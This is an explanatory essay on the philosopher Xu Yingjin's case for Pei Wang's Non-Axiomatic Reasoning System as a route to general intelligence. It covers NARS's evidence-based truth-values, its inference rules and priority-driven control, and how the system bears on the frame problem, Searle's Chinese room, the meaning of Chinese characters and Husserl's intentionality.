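# Xu Yingjin's support for Pei Wang's NARS as a route to general intelligence

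## Xu Yingjin, Pei Wang and how NARS works

Xu Yingjin is a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai. Since at least 2012 he has argued that the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), developed by the computer scientist Pei Wang, is a sounder starting point for artificial general intelligence (AGI) than mainstream machine learning. AGI means a machine that can deal with problems in many domains, including ones its makers did not foresee. NARS is an attempt to build such a machine around a logic. It takes in statements and draws conclusions from them one small step at a time. It has no axioms, which are statements that a system never revises. Later evidence can change any of its beliefs, even those a user typed in as facts.

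Xu was born in Shanghai in 1978, earned his doctorate in philosophy at Fudan in 2004 and became a full professor there in 2013, according to Fudan University's faculty page *Yingjin Xu*. Between those last two dates, he spent most of an academic year at the University of Notre Dame in the United States. His dissertation on Ludwig Wittgenstein won a national prize, and his best-known book, *Mind, Language, and Machine* (2013), connects Wittgenstein's thought with the philosophy of AI. He works mainly in analytic philosophy, but he also taught Fudan's first graduate course on twentieth-century Japanese philosophy, and in 2024 he won a Berggruen prize for a paper on digital life from a Confucian perspective.

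In the early 1980s, Wang found no course on AI at Peking University and nobody in his department working on it, as he recalls in his doctoral dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995). He read what he could find, and by his own account his 1986 master's thesis already contained almost all the ideas of NARS. That summer a classmate persuaded him to help translate *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book on minds and formal systems by the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Wang recognised many of his own ideas in it and wrote to Hofstadter, who arranged for him to come to Indiana University and supervised his dissertation, though he did not share all of Wang's opinions about intelligence. After some years in software companies, Wang moved in 2001 to Temple University in Philadelphia, where he is now an associate professor.

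Xu and Wang have written two papers together, both with Xu as first author. According to Wang's *Curriculum Vitae*, *The frame problem, the relevance problem, and a package solution to both* appeared in *Synthese* in 2012, and *Why is the Husserlian notion of "Intentionality" needed by Artificial General Intelligence?* appeared in *The Philosophical Forum* in 2018. The first paper deals with how an agent can ignore irrelevant information, and the second with what it takes for a machine's states to be about something. Wang had settled the main design of NARS long before either paper, so Xu was applying an existing design to philosophical problems.

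### Wang's definition of intelligence

The design starts from a definition. Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, identifies intelligence with a single principle: a system adapts to its surroundings even though it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it meets. Wang (1994), in *From Inheritance Relation to Non-Axiomatic Logic*, spells out what the shortage means for a machine:

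- The system is finite. Its capacity to process information is constant.
- It works in real time. New knowledge and new questions can arrive at any moment, and the questions have time limits attached.
- It is open. Any content may come in, provided the system's formal language can express it, so a new statement may well contradict an old belief.

By "insufficient", Wang means more than finite, which every computer's resources are. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, he observes that most AI systems have limited resources but attempt only goals for which those resources are enough. If an algorithm needs three seconds, its user usually gets nothing after two and gains nothing by waiting longer than three. If a disk is full, the user has to decide what to delete. In Wang's view, once somebody has found an algorithm for a problem and a machine that can run it, computation is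 enough and the problem no longer requires intelligence. He thinks it is fair that people stop calling a problem AI as soon as a program solves it, though AI researchers have long complained about this.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, objected in 2007 that resource limits do not belong in the definition. They argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that no one would rate a rat with human abilities above a human because its brain is smaller. Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that limited systems need not converge on unlimited ones as they get more resources.

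The rat example doesn't seem to count against Wang's definition, which gives no credit for a small brain. The definition requires a system to cope with problems that exceed its knowledge and resources, and even a very powerful machine will meet such problems if it can be asked anything. Legg and Hutter have a stronger point about how people use the word "intelligent". A machine with unlimited knowledge and resources would fail Wang's test, but few people would call it unintelligent. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang says a working definition should be close to common usage, exact, simple and fruitful as a guide to research, and he accepts that these standards can conflict. The case for his own definition has to rest mostly on its fruitfulness, meaning the quality of the system it leads a designer to build.

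### Evidence, frequency and confidence

If every belief is open to correction, the system needs to measure how well its experience supports each one. Mathematical logic does not need such a measure, because it starts from axioms and derives theorems that are true if the axioms are. Wang went back to the older term logic of Aristotle's syllogisms, in which every sentence links a subject to a predicate. The basic sentence in NARS is the inheritance statement, written S → P and read roughly as "S is a kind of P", as in robin → bird. In the idealised case the relation is transitive, so if robins are birds and birds are animals, robins are animals.

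Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, defines evidence for such a statement through instances and properties. An instance of S that is also an instance of P counts in favour, and an instance of S that is not an instance of P counts against. With properties the direction reverses: a property of P that S shares counts in favour, and a property of P that S lacks counts against. If w+ is the amount of positive evidence and w the total amount, the truth-value of the statement consists of two numbers:

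- frequency, f = w+/w
- confidence, c = w/(w + k)

Here k is a positive constant, usually 1. Wang calls it a "personality parameter" because a system with a larger k gains confidence more slowly and no single value is best for all systems.

Suppose a system has observed four swans, three of them white. For the statement that swans are white things, f is 3/4, or 0.75, and c is 4/5, or 0.80. A fifth swan would raise the frequency to 0.80 if white or lower it to 0.60 if black. These values differ by 0.20, which is 1 − c, and the same relation holds for any amount of evidence. Confidence therefore measures how little the next k units of evidence can shift the frequency, not the probability that the statement is true. It can't reach 1, because that would take an infinite amount of evidence.

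Now a second source reports six other swans, five of them white. The revision rule pools independent bodies of evidence about the same statement by adding them up:

| Evidence | w+ | w | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four swans | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Six other swans | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Pooled | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

If all six new swans had been black, the frequency would have fallen to 0.30, but the confidence would still have risen to 0.91. Disagreement between sources affects the frequency but not the confidence, which depends only on the amount of evidence.

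Pooling counts the same evidence twice if a swan appears in both reports. NARS therefore tags each belief with a list of serial numbers for the inputs behind it, and does not pool two beliefs whose lists overlap. But the lists have a maximum length, so the check can miss an overlap between beliefs that rest on many inputs. Wang admits this flaw and considers it inevitable in a system with insufficient resources.

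When several statements could answer a question, such as which birds are white, NARS ranks them by their expectation, e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2. The lower the confidence, the closer the expectation is to one half. The ten swans have an expectation of 0.77. A species that the system has seen only once, in a white specimen, has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of just 0.5, which gives an expectation of 0.75, so NARS ranks the swans slightly higher.

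### Deduction, induction and abduction

Most beliefs in NARS come from inference rather than from counting swans. A typical inference step takes two statements that share a term and derives a third. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, gives an example in which every input starts with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. With k at 1, each input is equivalent to nine pieces of evidence, all positive.

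Deduction combines "robins are birds" and "birds are animals" into "robins are animals." The confidence of the conclusion is the product of the premises' confidences and frequencies, here 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A further deduction, that a particular robin named Tweety is an animal, has a lower confidence of 0.73.

Induction generalises from a shared subject: Tweety is a robin and Tweety is yellow, so robins are yellow. Abduction works from a shared predicate: goldfinches are yellow and Tweety is yellow, so Tweety is a goldfinch. Both conclusions get a confidence of only 0.45 because the premises supply at most one piece of evidence, either one yellow robin or one shared property. The weight of that evidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and 0.81/(0.81 + 1) is 0.45. The weight cannot exceed 1 even when the premises are close to certain, so the confidence from one inductive or abductive step can never exceed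 1/(1 + k), or one half, whereas deduction has no ceiling below 1.

More cases can make up the difference. If a system performed the same induction on twelve separate yellow robins and pooled the results, the confidence would pass 0.9. NARS therefore treats the old division between valid deduction and invalid induction as a matter of degree. This does not solve the problem raised by David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past cases proves anything about the next one. Wang judges a conclusion by its agreement with past experience and makes no promise about the future. He says openly in the 1994 paper that the design assumes the future will resemble the past. A system that has to act on incomplete evidence must do so without a solution to Hume's problem.

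The abductive step also shows how local the reasoning is. Tweety cannot be both a robin and a goldfinch, but the rule uses only its two premises and still derives that Tweety is a goldfinch. NARS detects the conflict only if later inference happens to reach it.

In the same example, the system then receives a contradictory input, that Tweety is not an animal, with frequency 0 and confidence 0.9. The system's own conclusion that Tweety is an animal rests on the equivalent of 2.7 pieces of evidence and the new input on nine, so revision gives the conclusion a frequency of 0.23 and a confidence of 0.92. NARS then uses this result to revise the premises. The frequency of "birds are animals" falls from 1 to 0.93, and that of "robins are birds" falls to 0.96. In a textbook logic, the same contradiction would require rejecting one of the statements or allowing anything to follow. NARS instead lowers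 the frequency of the premises slightly and that of the conclusion, which the new input directly denies, much more.

All this belongs to the first of the logic's nine layers. The higher layers add sets, relations, variables, events in time, actions and goals. Every layer uses the same kind of truth-value.

### Sharing out processing time

Any single step takes very little computation, but a large stock of beliefs allows far more steps than the system has time for, and new questions keep arriving. NARS works on one task at a time, which may be a piece of knowledge to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. It stores tasks and beliefs together under the terms they contain, so the concept "bird" holds everything the system has about birds. As *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes, NARS then repeats a short cycle in which it picks a concept, picks a task and a belief within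 that concept, applies whatever rules fit the pair, and files the results.

The system makes each pick at random, weighted by priority, a number attached to every concept, task and belief. Priority depends on factors such as an item's quality, past usefulness and relevance to the present context. The system picks high-priority items often, but it still occasionally picks unpromising ones. Priorities fall over time. A question loses priority once the system has found a good answer, but usually keeps some because a better answer may still turn up. A task gains priority if inference keeps leading back to it. When memory is full, the system removes the items with the lowest priority.

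NARS therefore stops pursuing a line of thought when other tasks take priority for processing time, whether or not it has reached a solution. It may answer the same question differently on two occasions, depending on what else is in memory. *Memory and Control*, a set of lecture notes from Wang's course on the system, credits this approach with flexibility and creativity, and lists unpredictability and poor repeatability as drawbacks. It also calls the control part of NARS less mature than the logic, with details that still need testing and tuning. This is an important weakness for Xu's purposes. Anyone can check the formulas for frequency and confidence by hand, but whether the system finds the right premises in time depends on how well its priorities work in practice.

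Wang is still developing NARS. In January 2025 he said the current priorities were the input and output channels and the control mechanism. Programmers can use an open-source version, OpenNARS. The second edition of Wang's *Non-axiomatic Logic* (2025) turned the lecture-style first edition of 2013 into a textbook for a one-semester course, and a Chinese monograph, *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*, followed in 2026.

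## The frame problem: the 2012 case for building in limited knowledge

The frame problem began as a technical puzzle in logic, raised in 1969 by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI. They asked how a programmer can write down what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the puzzle with two rules. After someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves an object, it has the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, anyone would conclude that it is blue and in the garden. From these rules, deductive logic yields only that it is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

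The obvious remedy is to add "frame axioms", such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour or that painting it doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties this takes nearly M × N axioms, so a robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000. A simpler remedy is a default rule that properties stay the same unless there is evidence of a change. Under this rule, we conclude that a moved object keeps its colour, but must withdraw that conclusion if we learn that, say, it was moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. Early versions failed on simple cases. In a 1987 example, someone loads a gun, waits and fires, and the logic could not rule out that the gun had become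 unloaded during the wait. Later versions have more or less solved the technical puzzle.

Philosophers saw a wider problem behind it. Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrates it with a story about three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb is about to go off. The first robot, R1, pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in its memory but never inferred that the bomb would come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and it is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn when the bomb explodes. Their last model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things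 to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

R2D1 fails because sorting the relevant from the irrelevant also takes time. An agent has to ignore most of its knowledge without first examining it, and people do this constantly. For example, making a sandwich depends on the fact that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but nobody stops to consider it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a designer cannot draw the boundary in advance either, since anything an agent believes could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Last night's rain, for example, becomes relevant to the battery if the floor is wet and the wagon slides. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and considered it a fundamental barrier to explaining human belief as computation.

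### Xu and Wang's argument

Xu and Wang's 2012 paper in *Synthese* treats the frame problem as a question about semantic relevance. By this they mean inferential relations among the beliefs an agent has acquired, which help it to retrieve information and decide what to do when knowledge and time are short. Relevance in this sense depends on the particular agent, its history and its deadline. The argument then runs as follows:

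1. An agent that solves problems efficiently must be able to pick out semantically relevant beliefs.
2. A theory can explain how it does so only if the theory takes limits of knowledge and time into account.
3. Relevance logic, the Bayesian approach and Description Logic do not do justice to those limits.
4. NARS makes them its founding principle, so it is a better tool for the problem.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The objections below to the three rivals are reconstructed from Wang's other work and from how each theory operates.

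Relevance logic tightens the meaning of "if … then". In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a robot with inconsistent records about a wagon could validly conclude that the moon is made of cheese. Relevance logicians block this by requiring premise and conclusion to share some content. But R1D1's conclusions already met this requirement. The turning of the wheels follows from pulling the wagon, and it shares content with the plan. Relevance logic determines which conclusions are legitimate, but not which to draw first or when to stop.

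The Bayesian approach represents beliefs as probabilities and counts one fact as relevant to another if learning the first would change the probability of the second. It handles incomplete knowledge far better than plain deductive logic. But assigning a probability to every combination of n yes-or-no facts takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, more than a billion for 30 facts. Bayesian networks need fewer because they record only direct dependencies. Somebody still has to decide which facts depend on which, or an algorithm has to learn this from data about variables that somebody chose, so part of the relevance problem remains.

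In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang makes a different complaint in a one-line summary of a 2004 article. He says that Bayesianism has no general rule for revising beliefs. Bayes' rule can take in a new fact if the original probability assignment covers it, but it can't repair the assignment itself, for instance when something turns up that the designer never listed. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero also always stays at zero, because the rule multiplies by the starting value. NARS has no such fixed starting point, because it treats its initial beliefs as evidence to pool with the rest.

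The two approaches also differ on what counts as evidence. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe, which fits the second statement, seems to support the first. Many Bayesians accept this but say the support is minute. In NARS, a white shoe is not evidence about the colour of ravens, because it is not a raven. The difference matters when an agent has little time, because if every object in the room lends a little support to every generalisation, nothing is strictly irrelevant and R2D1 would have to weigh everything.

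Description Logic is a family of languages for organising knowledge into formally defined concepts, from which a program can infer, for example, that every wagon is a vehicle. Relevance then depends on how concepts connect in a hierarchy whose definitions the designer has fixed. In the standard versions, an exception contradicts a definition, whereas in NARS it would lower a statement's frequency. Variants with probabilities or degrees of membership are less strict, but they still depend on the designer's definitions.

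The charge that these theories neglect time needs qualifying. Designers of description logics study closely how much computation reasoning takes, and often restrict a language so that programs can finish reasoning in it. Wang could answer that they have made resources sufficient by shrinking the problem. Bayesian programs that work by random sampling are a harder case for him, because they give a rough answer early and a better one later, much as NARS does. The objection to the Bayesian approach therefore rests more on its fixed stock of hypotheses than on its use of time.

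### Dennett's robot in NARS

Two features of NARS are relevant to the bomb example. An inference step needs premises that share a term, and priorities guide which beliefs the system uses. The following account is a simplified reconstruction from the design, not a record of a test.

The goal of getting the battery out of the room directs processing to the concept "battery". There the system finds the belief that the battery is on the wagon, and derives a further goal of getting the wagon out. This leads to the concept "wagon", which holds the beliefs that pulling the wagon brings out whatever is on it and that the bomb is on the wagon. Because these two beliefs share a term, the system concludes in one step that the bomb will come out too. In another step, through "bomb", it predicts the loss of the battery.

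The system needs no frame axioms for any of this. Its belief about the colour of the walls stays in place until contrary evidence arrives. R2D1 had to examine a belief in order to ignore it, but this system doesn't, because a belief it never selects takes up no inference time. It can also act on the best plan found so far, whereas R1D1 had to complete its proofs.

But the robot can still make R1's mistake. The belief that the wagon has four wheels also contains the term "wagon", so the shared-term requirement doesn't exclude it, and the robot may act before it has used the belief about the bomb. The shared term makes the right inference possible, but whether it happens in time depends largely on the priority of the belief about the bomb. Suppose that "wagon" holds twenty beliefs, that the robot has time to pick ten times, and that the chance of picking a belief is proportional to its priority,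 which stays fixed. If all twenty have the same priority, the robot will use the belief about the bomb in 40% of cases. The figure rises to 99% if that belief has ten times the priority of each of the others, and falls to 5% if it has a tenth.

### Whether priorities presuppose relevance

Priority in NARS depends partly on relevance to the present context. This explanation isn't strictly circular, because the system can estimate relevance from recent activity without already knowing what is relevant. For example, it raises the priority of "bomb" if its designers have just mentioned a bomb or if several lines of inference have led to the concept. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, ask how a mind with no foreknowledge of relevance can still form expectations of it that aren't arbitrary. A NARS priority is an expectation of this kind, based on experience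 and sometimes wrong.

Such expectations work best when new problems resemble old ones, but Fodor is worried about problems that don't. In a robot that has only pulled wagons across dry floors, the belief about last night's rain will have a low priority. NARS could still reach it through "floor" and "wet", but it would have to select each link in time. If three links each had the 40% chance from the example above, NARS would have about a 6% chance of completing the chain.

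Storing beliefs under their terms does not remove this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point with search engines, which can find every page mentioning both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. Fast retrieval doesn't explain how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, further objects that computation responds to the form of symbols, whereas relevance depends on what they are about. A dinner invitation may come by email, by post or in conversation, and a guest may respond to it with wine, flowers or a toy for the host's child. Miracchi doubts that formal rules can keep track of such variety outside restricted settings. The objection also applies to NARS, because its shared-term requirement is a formal rule. If a camera identifies "a ticking device"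 on the wagon, and the robot keeps its knowledge of explosions under "bomb", the two beliefs have no term in common. NARS can learn the missing link, so the objection isn't fatal, but until it does, the robot can't connect the device with the danger of an explosion.

This may count less against Xu and Wang if, as the philosopher Sheldon Chow argues, people do not solve the hardest version of the frame problem either. Nobody in daily life works out what really bears on a question, including the connections that no one has noticed yet. Scientists attempt this, but it takes teams of them many years. People do manage to keep their knowledge organised so that useful items come to mind in time. Chow compares this with looking for a Sherlock Holmes novel in a large bookcase, where any search method is only as good as the shelving. A quick rule isn't enough by itself, since an agent that always consulted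 the top three items on its shopping list would be fast but useless.

Chow's view helps Xu and Wang more than it hurts them. They define relevance in terms of relations among an agent's own beliefs, and NARS is a proposed way to organise those beliefs, using concepts and changing priorities. It doesn't have to meet a standard that people fail to meet. But "package solution", the phrase in the paper's title, is too strong. NARS provides a mechanism that could learn a good organisation, but whether it does so with a memory of human size is an empirical question. The applications that Wang lists, such as medical diagnosis, driver collision warning and anomaly detection in smart cities, don't settle it, because in work of this kind the designers have already chosen the domain, and with it much of what could be relevant.

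Large language models also weaken any claim that a system must be built like NARS to handle everyday relevance. In the standard design, a model computes a weight for every piece of the text so far and gives most of them little influence on the next word. It still processes the irrelevant information, but it does so in parallel, using a lot of computing power, while R2D1 went through its list one item at a time. This method is enough for much practical planning, though it doesn't answer Fodor's question about relevant facts that the model never retrieves.

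### The "mortal's view"

Xu has another reason for assuming insufficient knowledge, which does not depend on the frame problem. In *How to Make Artificial Intelligence Capable of Speaking Human Language?*, Xu and Chen (2022) contrast a "God's-eye view" with a "mortal's view". On the God's-eye view, programmers have sufficient knowledge of at least some aspects of the outside world and build it into the system. The example is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from around 1970, which conversed about blocks in a simulated world and moved them. On the mortal's view, programmers know only the inferential relations among the symbols inside the system, not whether these match causal relations in the world.

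Xu and Chen argue that designers should assume a system's knowledge is limited. Sufficient knowledge would need no revision, so a designer who assumes sufficiency must treat some of the system's knowledge as unchangeable. They argue that the system then loses the flexibility it should have.

But knowledge that needs no revision can still permit it. An airline may regard its timetable as complete today and correct it tomorrow. SHRDLU itself updated its records whenever it moved a block, but it could not discover that a record had been wrong all along, because its simulated world consisted only of those records. The argument works against designs like SHRDLU's, in which no evidence could ever count against the stored knowledge, and against Bayesian hypotheses with a probability of zero, but not against every designer who starts from confident assumptions.

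Even where the argument from revisability works, it doesn't support NARS in particular. Xu and Chen themselves group NARS with Paul Churchland's "neurosemantics", a theory of meaning based on neural networks. The standard theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, lets an agent give up any belief that is not a truth of logic. It also assumes that the agent has drawn every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no finite machine could do. Such an agent has limited knowledge but unlimited computing power. The argument therefore supports only the first half of Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources. For the second half, Xu has to rely on the frame problem.

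NARS also has fixed parts, since experience can change its beliefs but not its rules of inference. Wang called his 2006 book on the system *Rigid Flexibility*. So Xu can argue only that fixed knowledge about the world makes a system inflexible, not that any fixed element does.

An earlier paper, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Wittgenstein's On Certainty?* (Xu 2014), suggests a more moderate position, in which some beliefs are held more firmly than others. Xu discusses Wittgenstein's comparison of our beliefs to a river, where some propositions form the bed along which the others flow, but the bed can shift. Xu concludes that a cognitive system should avoid representing large numbers of truisms in its reasoning, or it will be neither compact nor efficient. Frame axioms are such truisms. NARS can give a truism high confidence and low priority, so that the system rarely spends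 time on it but can still revise it. However, the low priority also means the system may overlook the truism on the rare occasion when it is false.

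## Meaning in a machine: Chinese characters, Husserl and private language

On the mortal's view, designers can't tell whether the relations among a system's symbols match the world, so it is unclear whether the symbols mean anything to the system. The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that they do not. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shape in the rulebook and passes out other characters, which the people outside take for a native speaker's answers. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (meaning).

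### Meaning as experienced relations

Logicians usually give a formal language its meaning by assigning each word to an object or relation in some domain. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, objects that such an assignment settles what the words mean to the person who made it. The system may have no access to it. So far he agrees with Searle. But he then defines meaning through the system's own history, using the inheritance statement S → P ("S is a kind of P"). The meaning of a term T consists of two sets:

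- its extension, {x | x → T}, which contains the known special cases of T
- its intension, {x | T → x}, which contains the known generalisations of T

If the term "bird" has never appeared in a system's input, it means nothing to that system. Once "bird → animal" arrives, the term has a little meaning, and "robin → bird" adds more. The system never uses all of a term's meaning at once, because its priorities determine which part it uses at a given moment.

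Xu (2012) turned this theory against Searle in *如何让电脑真正懂汉语？* ("How can a computer be made to really understand Chinese?"), a paper in the Chinese journal *Studies in Logic*. He argues that the Chinese room rests on two assumptions: a sharp split between syntax and semantics, and externalism, the view that a symbol gets its content from its relation to objects outside the system. Xu rejects both. He argues that if meaning can consist of relations within a network, a computer can have access to it.

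It is doubtful that Searle relies on externalism, though. In his 1983 book *Intentionality*, he defended the view that meanings are in the head. When critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, he replied that the camera would only give the man in the room more symbols he couldn't read. An externalist should have found the robot more promising. To defeat Searle's argument, Xu therefore has to show that relations inside a system can amount to understanding, which rejecting externalism doesn't do by itself.

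### Chinese characters in NARS

Xu starts from Chinese because its verbs barely inflect and its word order is fairly free, which suggests to him that meaning does more of the work than syntax. He also starts from characters, not words. His guide is Xu Shen, a scholar of the first and second centuries whose dictionary, the *Shuowen Jiezi*, covers 9,353 characters and describes six ways of forming them. Xu gives each a counterpart in NARS:

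| Method | Example | Counterpart in NARS |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 日, "sun" | The character's shape links it to stored images of the thing |
| Indication | 上, "above" | The term stands for a value on one dimension of perception |
| Joined meanings | 武, "martial" | The parts' meanings combine as a product |
| Meaning plus sound | 江, "river" | As above, with a link to a pronunciation |
| Derivation | 燬, "blaze", from 火, "fire" | The new term shares the old one's meaning but not its sound |
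| Borrowing | 离, a bird's name, later "to leave" | Two separate terms share one written form |

The terms in a NARS network can be images as well as words. In Xu's example for 鸟 ("bird"), the extension contains two stored images of birds and the intension contains "fly".

Compound characters are harder. Xu Shen explains 武 as 止, "stop", plus 戈, "dagger-axe", on the idea that martial power puts a stop to weapons. Xu combines the parts of such a character with the Cartesian product, which pairs every member of one set with every member of another. Writing E for extension and I for intension, his general formula gives:

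- E(止 × 戈) = {(x, y) | x ∈ E(止) and y ∈ E(戈)}
- I(止 × 戈) = {(x, y) | x ∈ I(止) and y ∈ I(戈)}

Suppose the system believes that 止 is an action and an ending, and that 戈 is a weapon and a metal object. The intension of 武 then has four members: (action, weapon), (action, metal object), (ending, weapon) and (ending, metal object). The third comes closest to Xu Shen's explanation. The compound also keeps the inferences that its parts supported, because of a general equivalence:

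(S₁ × S₂) → (P₁ × P₂) ⇔ (S₁ → P₁) and (S₂ → P₂)

But the pair (ending, weapon) leaves out how the two are related, so it fits "putting an end to weapons" and "ending something by means of weapons" equally well. In Wang's notation, a product is normally the subject of a statement that names the relation, as in (cat × fish) → eat, but the formula for 武 has no such statement. Many modern scholars of early Chinese writing take 止 here as a foot, so that 武 depicts someone marching with a weapon. This is nearly the opposite of Xu Shen's reading, yet the product formula fits both.

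Xu accepts that the relations between parts vary too much for any general rule, and relies on later sentences to narrow the meaning. Two parts with ten links each would give a hundred pairs, but he thinks this is better than discarding the right pair too early. Wang's semantics allows for such narrowing, because beliefs about a compound add to its meaning and the system can't always trace these additions back to the parts. NARS would therefore have to learn much of the meaning of 武 from its use.

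The method works better for verbs, where the relation has a name. From "people eat rice" and "sheep eat grass", the system records (person × rice) and (sheep × grass) as instances of "eat". If it also has the information that people are primates and animals, that sheep are hoofed creatures and animals, and that rice and grass are plants, the one general pair that covers both instances is (animal × plant). The system then treats eating as a relation between animals and plants until a sentence such as "people eat pigs" corrects it.

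For 黄金, "yellow gold", Xu uses the intersection of the two extensions, the things that are both yellow and gold, instead of the product. This is a problem for his claim that no content-neutral rule forms compound meanings in his model. Both operations apply to any two terms, whatever they mean, and the choice between them depends on grammar, namely whether the word is a modifier plus a noun or has some other structure. Xu replies that the system could start with a few labelled examples, extend them by analogy and correct its mistakes later, but syntax would still have a role in choosing the operation.

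The paper proposes a design and doesn't report a working program. One of its arguments is also out of date. Xu argued that a system with a ready-made dictionary couldn't handle new words such as 坑爹 (slang for a rip-off), which speakers made from the older 坑人, "to cheat people". That was a fair criticism of hand-built dictionaries, but large language models have since learned to handle such words from text, without anyone giving them a theory of how characters are formed.

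### Are they still only symbols?

Searle could reply that NARS only gives the man in the room more rules to follow. He could file "鸟 → 动物", count the evidence for it and revise the entry when told to, without knowing it means that birds are animals. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar complaint, comparing the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more unknown characters.

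Wang answers that his definition isn't circular in this way. It identifies the meaning of a term with the term's relations to other terms, rather than reducing it to the meanings of those terms. These relations aren't arbitrary, because they come from the system's interactions with its environment. The inheritance relation also has a fixed meaning, because the rules of inference are built around it, so the system can make some use of even a statement made up entirely of new terms.

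This deals with the dictionary problem, but relations among terms may still not determine what any of them is about. Suppose one system has learned only "robin → bird" and "bird → animal", and another only "trout → fish" and "fish → animal". If we replace all the words with arbitrary strings, the two networks have the same structure, and nothing in either shows which one is about birds. A larger network would share its structure with fewer others, but size alone can't guarantee that its structure is unique.

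Perception would help give a machine's terms meaning. *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience* extends Wang's theory to robots by letting nodes in the network stand for sensors and actions, and Xu's images of birds play a similar role. However, Wang doesn't think a system needs senses for its terms to have meaning. He regards a stream of sentences as real experience, though much coarser than ours, and calls it chauvinistic to say that a term means nothing to a machine because the machine lacks human experience.

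Xu seems to want more than this. *人工智能可能具有想象力吗?* ("Can artificial intelligence have imagination?", Xu 2023) argues that ChatGPT can't grasp the true meaning of expressions based on bodily feeling because it has no body. By that standard, a NARS that receives only text would fail too. Xu adds that even future machines with bodies would retain part of this defect, because they would be made of different material from living things. This is hard to reconcile with his 2012 claim that a suitably programmed computer could read Chinese texts as people do. He could defend the weaker claim that such a computer would understand many Chinese expressions but miss part of the meaning of others.

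The best answer to Searle is to ask what understanding requires beyond using a term correctly. A robot might recognise birds, predict what they will do, apply 鸟 to them and correct itself when it is wrong. The man in the room carries out only one part of this process, so his ignorance doesn't settle what the whole system understands. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand no Chinese. This is a strong reply if understanding has to be conscious, because the man would have no conscious grasp of Chinese. Xu and Wang's theory explains how meaning guides reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that a system which reasons this way is conscious.

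### Husserl's notion of intentionality

Searle says the program lacks "intentionality", the property mental states have of being about something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, Franz Brentano revived philosophers' interest in the idea in 1874. Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, made it central to his account of consciousness. Xu and Wang's 2018 paper takes its title from the question of why AGI needs Husserl's version of intentionality.

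Husserl distinguished the object of a thought from the way the thought presents it. "The victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" both pick out Napoleon, but someone can think of him as one without thinking of him as the other. A thought can also be about something that doesn't exist, such as the god Jupiter. And an experience goes beyond what is strictly given. A person who sees the front of a house expects it to have a back, and can be surprised to find that the front is only part of a film set.

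Wang's semantics has a counterpart to each of these features, though this comparison is based on his semantics, not on the argument of the 2018 paper. The two descriptions of Napoleon would be two terms with different relations, which the system could connect once it learned that they apply to the same man. "Jupiter → god" gives "Jupiter" a meaning whether or not there is such a god. The belief that houses have backs can stay in memory until the system uses it to form an expectation, which later evidence may overturn. An externalist theory has more difficulty with the first two cases, because both descriptions of Napoleon refer to the same man and "Jupiter" refers to nothing.

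These parallels concern the structure of what a thought is about. Husserl was also describing conscious experience, and his followers disagree about whether a machine could have intentionality in the full sense. Yang (2023), in *人工智慧是否「具有思想」？* ("Does artificial intelligence 'have thoughts'?"), accepts that AI can think and can possess systematic knowledge, but argues that having thoughts depends on a network of perceptual experience that belongs to a living body and is open to the world and to other people. Mensch (1991), in *Phenomenology and artificial intelligence*, argues by contrast that intentionality looks like an unanalysable primitive only if we ignore time. Seen over time, he argues, it is a rule-governed process of synthesis, which a machine could carry out as well as a person.

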